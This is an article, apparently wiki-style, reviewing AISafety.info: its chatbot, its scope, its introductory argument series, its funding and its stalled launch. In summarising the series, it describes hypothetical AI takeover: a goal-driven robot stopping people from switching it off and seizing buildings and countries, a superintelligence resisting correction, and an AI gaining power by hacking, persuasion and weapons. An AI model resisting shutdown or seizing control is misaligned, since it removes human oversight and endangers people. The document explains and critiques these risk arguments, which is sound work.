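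No one seems to have published a measured test of the AISafety.info chatbot's accuracy or of its effect on what people believe. Such a test would not be hard to run. Another participant in the 2025 discussion had tested articles and videos about AI risk on about 300 people, asking them before and after to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Anyone who added AI to the list or moved it up counted as converted, and typically between 30% and 65% did. The participant suggested using the same survey for the other developer's chatbot. It would measure whether a chatbot changes minds but not whether its answers are accurate, and a chatbot that invented frightening facts might score very well. Measuring accuracy would require checking each claim in a sample of answers against the passage it cites.

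The project set itself one outside standard, the approval of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated funding appeal, the team committed to finishing "an improved chatbot that MIRI is happy with". The team did not explain what would satisfy MIRI, or whether accuracy or persuasiveness mattered more. With extra money, it also wanted to make the chatbot "actually useful as an epistemic rationality assistant", meaning a tool that helps people reason well about what to believe. Neither the team nor MIRI appears to have announced that the improved version was finished.

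## What the site covers, and its funding and activity from 2024 to 2026

The chatbot will try to answer almost anything about AI, but the editors write about a narrower subject. The June 2026 version of AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* describes their focus as dangers on the scale of human extinction that come from unintended behaviour in future AI systems.

The site's subject excludes misuse even at that scale. A deadly virus that an AI designs on a person's orders is outside the subject, however many people it kills, but one that an AI makes to get people out of its way is within it. The site's introduction includes engineered bioweapons among the means an AI might use to take over. The limits on scale and on future systems exclude most present harms, such as biased hiring software or faked videos. The editors call this their primary subject, so there are exceptions, such as the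 fellows' answer about technological unemployment.

The page had changed a little since October 2024, when AISafety.info listed four limits and gave ChatGPT as an example of the current systems it was not referring to. The team later merged two of the limits, dropped the ChatGPT example and added that many smaller risks also matter. In 2024 the site promised to try to "mention" all the major positions when researchers disagree. By 2026 this had become "represent", a higher standard because representing a position takes more than naming someone who holds it.

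### What is on the site

Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* has a copy of the March 2026 home page, which shows a short introduction followed by four advanced sections that go deeper into the basic ideas, predictions about future AI, alignment research and AI governance. The site had 280 live answers at its soft launch in October 2023 and, by the team's count, more than 300 articles in 2025. It therefore grew slowly after the fellowships, although the editors also rewrote older answers.

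The home page's "Get involved" button leads to the "How can I help?" FAQ, which is for people who want to work on AI safety or support it. Severin T. Seehrich and a user called steven0461 announced this FAQ on LessWrong in June 2023. The team added a wiki of AI safety memes in July 2024.

LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials*, a list of posts meant for outsiders, shows how forum readers rated these additions. The soft launch had 120 points, the "How can I help?" FAQ had 59 and the memes wiki had 37. A May 2025 request for comments on two new introductions had 6 points and five comments. The low score is weak evidence about the introductions' quality, because requests for feedback rarely attract many votes and the introductions were for the general public. The team had hoped for a lot of criticism but got very little there.

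### The introduction, step by step

One of the new introductions is a continuous essay, and the other is a numbered series of short articles. AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* sums up the series in four claims: AI far smarter than people may arrive soon, it may end up opposed to us, the consequences could include extinction, and humanity has no real plan.

The series starts with recent progress, then argues that AI won't stop at the human level. *Human-level is not the limit* points out that evolution can't plan ahead and that the birth canal limits the size of a human head, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Signals in a computer can also travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain. With a million times the computing power, a machine could do a year's thinking in about half a minute. The hardware used to train a model can also run many copies of it, so there would probably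 soon be many copies of the first human-level AI.

It is less certain how soon superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in most important domains, would follow. *The road from human level to superintelligent AI may be short* acknowledges this, but notes that even the more gradual scenarios under discussion take years, not centuries. The site's writers expect superintelligent systems to pursue goals of their own.

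The next step is the alignment problem. *AI's goals may not match ours* distinguishes between controlling what a present chatbot says and making a superintelligence safe. Companies can mostly stop chatbots from producing slurs or advice on hiding a corpse. A system whose work nobody can check would have to value the right things even in situations unlike its training, and nobody knows how to ensure that. There may also be only one chance to get it right, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals might resist correction.

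AISafety.info's *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us* explains this conflict with a thought experiment about Peelie, a robot that cares only about peeling oranges. Peelie has reason to acquire money for oranges and knives, to stop people from switching it off, and to seize the building and then the country, in case someone there tries to take the building back. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that many of the same strategies are useful for very different goals. According to the article, nobody is likely to build a Peelie, but the same logic applies to any powerful system with goals unlike ours, even much more complicated ones.

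A reader asked why Peelie couldn't have a second goal of not harming humans. The team replied that this is a key question, and that the threat would be much smaller if a typical superintelligence placed significant value on people. So the argument depends heavily on the previous step's claim that such a value is hard to instil. The essay says it might be hard because an AI told to make people happy could learn a crude version of what they wanted and decide that drugging them was the most efficient way.

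AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* compares a superintelligence to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. An amateur can't predict Carlsen's moves but can predict that he will win. The article acknowledges that this reasoning only works where there are many possible strategies, and argues that the real world has plenty. An AI could make money, persuade people, hack computers or develop weapons. Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin, made billions without having to show that he was human. A footnote sets aside the possibility of several misaligned AIs, which might keep each other in check and leave people unharmed, or might join forces.

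The last step before the wider implications is AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, which argues that survivors of a pandemic or a nuclear war could rebuild, but an AI that had taken over would keep control. The AI might kill people because they could build a rival AI, or make the planet uninhabitable by using its surface for building materials.

A commenter on the article about goals asked whether we really want AI to share our goals, given our wars and pollution. The commenter imagined a superintelligence that read everything, adopted the teachings of Jesus and began giving away billionaires' money. In the article on permanence, the writers partly answer this. They don't want to freeze present human values, which may turn out to be wrong. But they argue that moral reflection doesn't come automatically with competence, so the commenter's AI would need to be aligned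 in some way before it could improve on us.

The writers say "may" at most of these steps and give no probabilities for them. Suppose the conclusion needs six claims to hold, each with the same probability $p$ given that the earlier ones hold. The probability of the whole chain is then $p^6$:

| Probability of each step (invented) | Probability of the conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 74% |
| 80% | 26% |
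| 50% | under 2% |

Two readers can thus find every step plausible and still disagree greatly about the conclusion. The table can't provide an overall estimate because it leaves out other ways the same outcome could happen. It does show why the series would be more useful if the writers indicated how confident they are at each step.

### Progress since the introduction

The account of AI progress has aged the most. In the version posted on LessWrong in 2025, AISafety.info's *AI is advancing fast*, the writers used estimates from that April. Spending on the largest training runs was growing 2.6 times a year, and the computation available per dollar 1.35 times. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. Together these give

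$$2.6 \times 1.35 \approx 3.5 \quad \text{and} \quad 3.5 \times 3 \approx 10.5,$$

so computing power would grow about 3.5 times a year, and "effective" computing power, which includes the better software, more than ten times.

These rates don't quite fit the article's next claim, that the largest training runs of 2024 used billions of times more computing power than those of 2010. Growth of 3.5 times a year for 14 years gives a factor of about 43 million. The claim's footnote links to an estimate of four to five times a year, and 4.5 times a year gives a factor of over a billion. The claim is therefore consistent with its source, but the article's two factors don't account for all of the growth.

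The writers used GPT-4o as their example of a general language model and said that progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of problems hard even for experts, had been modest, "although we haven't checked in the past hour". These examples were bound to date quickly. By early 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was using data from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The article also says that AI's "horizon length" doubles every seven months. Horizon length is the time a skilled person needs for a task that an AI completes half the time. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, using measurements by the evaluator METR, puts the horizon at about 17 hours in April 2026, although METR considers its measurements above 16 hours less reliable. The doubling time since 2023 is 129 days. At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with a little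 over threefold if it doubles every seven months. Two forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated similar doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months.

The old figures understate how fast AI is improving, so correcting them would strengthen this step of the argument. The team directs readers to its website for the latest version of each article, where some of the numbers may have changed. A newcomer who follows a link to the 2025 text reads a description of AI that is more than a year and a half old.

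### Informing and advocating

The March 2026 home page opens with "Smarter-than-human AI may come soon", followed by "It could lead to human extinction". One link under the headline is labelled "I need more arguments". This is odd for a site whose stated aim is to inform people, since it implies that visitors are there to be convinced.

The emphasis on extinction was not new. An older AISafety.info page, also called *Intro to AI safety*, opened in much the same way, followed by "Wait, really?" and "Yes". The emphasis is also consistent with the about page, where the team promises only not to advocate for any "particular policy". *A case for AI safety*, the site's continuous essay, reports that a growing group of people want to slow or stop AI development as a first step, and adds that nobody can currently enforce a pause. It doesn't endorse a pause, but it does express hope that wider understanding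 will build "the collective will to demand better safeguards", which is a political aim but not a specific policy.

The site argues for a belief, most clearly in the essay. The essay compares humanity facing a superintelligence to a novice facing a grandmaster and calls defeat inevitable, while the series mostly says that an AI "may" or "could" win. When the team asked for criticism in AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request*, it described the introductions as "a frank presentation of our beliefs". The about page says that the content should reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general. The content can do both only where the team agrees with those researchers.

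AISafety.info's treatment of expert opinion is a good test of its promise to represent every major position. The April 2025 version of its article *Experts are highly concerned* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the existential risk above 50% but lowers that to 10 to 20% because others disagree, and Yoshua Bengio, who gives 20%. It also lists the heads of several AI companies and rejects the idea that they talk about extinction to promote their products. It gives Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who dismiss the risk, half a sentence and two links, without explaining their reasons.

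The same article cites a survey in which researchers who specialise in alignment and existential risk gave a median estimate of 30% for an existential disaster from misaligned AI. People who think the risk is negligible rarely choose that career, so the survey can't show what AI researchers as a whole believe. The article identifies the group correctly but doesn't mention this problem.

The team has also made some effort to be balanced. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* links to a list of arguments that AI safety might be less important, and includes a warning that some of the recommended introductions are out of date. Under the Peelie article, a team member asked the reader who had objected whether the text tried "to explain rather than persuade". Still, the main introduction gives the case for concern at length and leaves most of the replies to it for other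 pages.

The home page also does little to prevent a failure that the team described in its AISafety.info funding application, in which readers learn that AI will be powerful but not that alignment is hard. Such readers might conclude that their own country should build it first. Under "I need more arguments", the home page links to four steps of the series: AI is advancing fast, it may pursue goals, it can win a conflict against us, and experts are highly concerned. It does not link directly to the step on why alignment is hard. Visitors will find that step if they read on through the series, and other answers also cover the problem. For example, AISafety.info's *Why would misaligned AI pose a threat that we can't deal with?* says that proposed solutions have deep problems and that people may have to succeed on the first critical try. Adding a link to the missing step would be an easy improvement.

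### "Keep Stampy Alive"

The team wrote on its donation page that "Stampy is about to die", using the name for the whole project. It said AISafety.info usually cost about $12,000 a month, but a "skeleton crew" was running it for $6,000. The team asked for $40,000, which it expected to last three to four months. That estimate only works if spending returned to roughly the usual level, because $40,000 would last more than six months at $6,000 a month.

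The appeal had raised $375 by February 2026 and $395 by May. The total was 1% of the goal and would cover about one day's usual spending.

The page has no date, but the appeal most likely dates from late 2024 or the first half of 2025, if the project had no other large income. At the time, the team was committed to "finishing a video with Rob Miles", and such a video was still at the script stage in January 2025. If the project spent $12,000 a month from January 2024, the $99,000 from Lightspeed would have lasted until around September 2024, and the further $97,000, which was probably for the project, until around May 2025.

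The project may have had some funding. In autumn 2023 the team had also applied to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, but it never added the outcome to its Manifund page. AISafety.info is legally a project of Ashgro Inc, an American charity that hosts such projects. Charities of this kind normally report the money of all their projects together, so outsiders can't easily see what one project received. The AISafety.info document behind the about page includes a note about a planned article on who writes and funds the site, to be linked from the footer. In March 2026 the footer named Miles and Ashgro and had a donation link, but no link to such an article.

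Manifund also gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who choose projects to support. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, none of them to AISafety.info. Other outreach projects received grants, including about $100,000 for a feature film on people gradually losing power to AI, $11,000 for a TikTok channel and $10,000 for a musical. In June 2025 the regrantor Gavin Leech named AISafety.info and three other groups that introduce people to the field, and said that three of the four struggled to get institutional funding, without saying which three. AISafety.info was probably one of them.

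Most of the signed praise comes from donors or people working on related projects. On the AISafety.info donation page, Pip Foweraker called the project "important infrastructure" that was strongly positive for safety. Richard Schwall, presumably the Rick Schwall whose organisation paid for the first fellowship, thought it looked promising. Kabir Kumar, who runs another volunteer AI safety project, praised the team's work on Manifund. Durham AI Safety's *AI Safety and Why It Matters* is better evidence that the site is useful. It repeats the opening of the introduction's summary almost word for word, so at least one local group thought the text good enough to put on its own site.

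### The unfinished video and the project in 2026

The full launch on Miles's YouTube channel depended on a video. In January 2025, *Feedback wanted! On script for an upcoming ~12 minute Rob Miles video*, a post by team member melissasamworth (2025), asked EA Forum readers to comment on the script. People elsewhere in the effective altruism movement had told the team that most AI safety material was too technical or specific, and the team wanted an engaging overview that didn't take too long. Miles was to help shape the video and appear in it, and AISafety.info planned to put it on the home page.

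The text of the March 2026 home page does not mention a video. The team seems never to have announced the full launch, so it probably did not happen in the form planned in 2023. In its May 2025 request for feedback, the team predicted between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views for the new introductions, which was modest given that the site had 20,000 visitors a month two years earlier.

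Alignment Ecosystem Development's *Volunteer projects* list, last updated on 24 March 2026, marks AISafety.info as active. It gives the same status to the Alignment Research Dataset, which needed a maintainer; Stampede, a chatbot framework for Miles's Discord server, which needed a new developer; and AlignmentSearch, the McGill students' prototype from 2023. The label evidently includes projects that nobody is doing much work on.

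The same list includes a proposed test of how well people understand AI risk, with versions taking from 30 seconds to half an hour. The team could use it to check whether readers learn that alignment is hard, but the proposal had no owner in March 2026. That month, the home page asked visitors to take a three-minute survey to help the team decide on its strategy and priorities.
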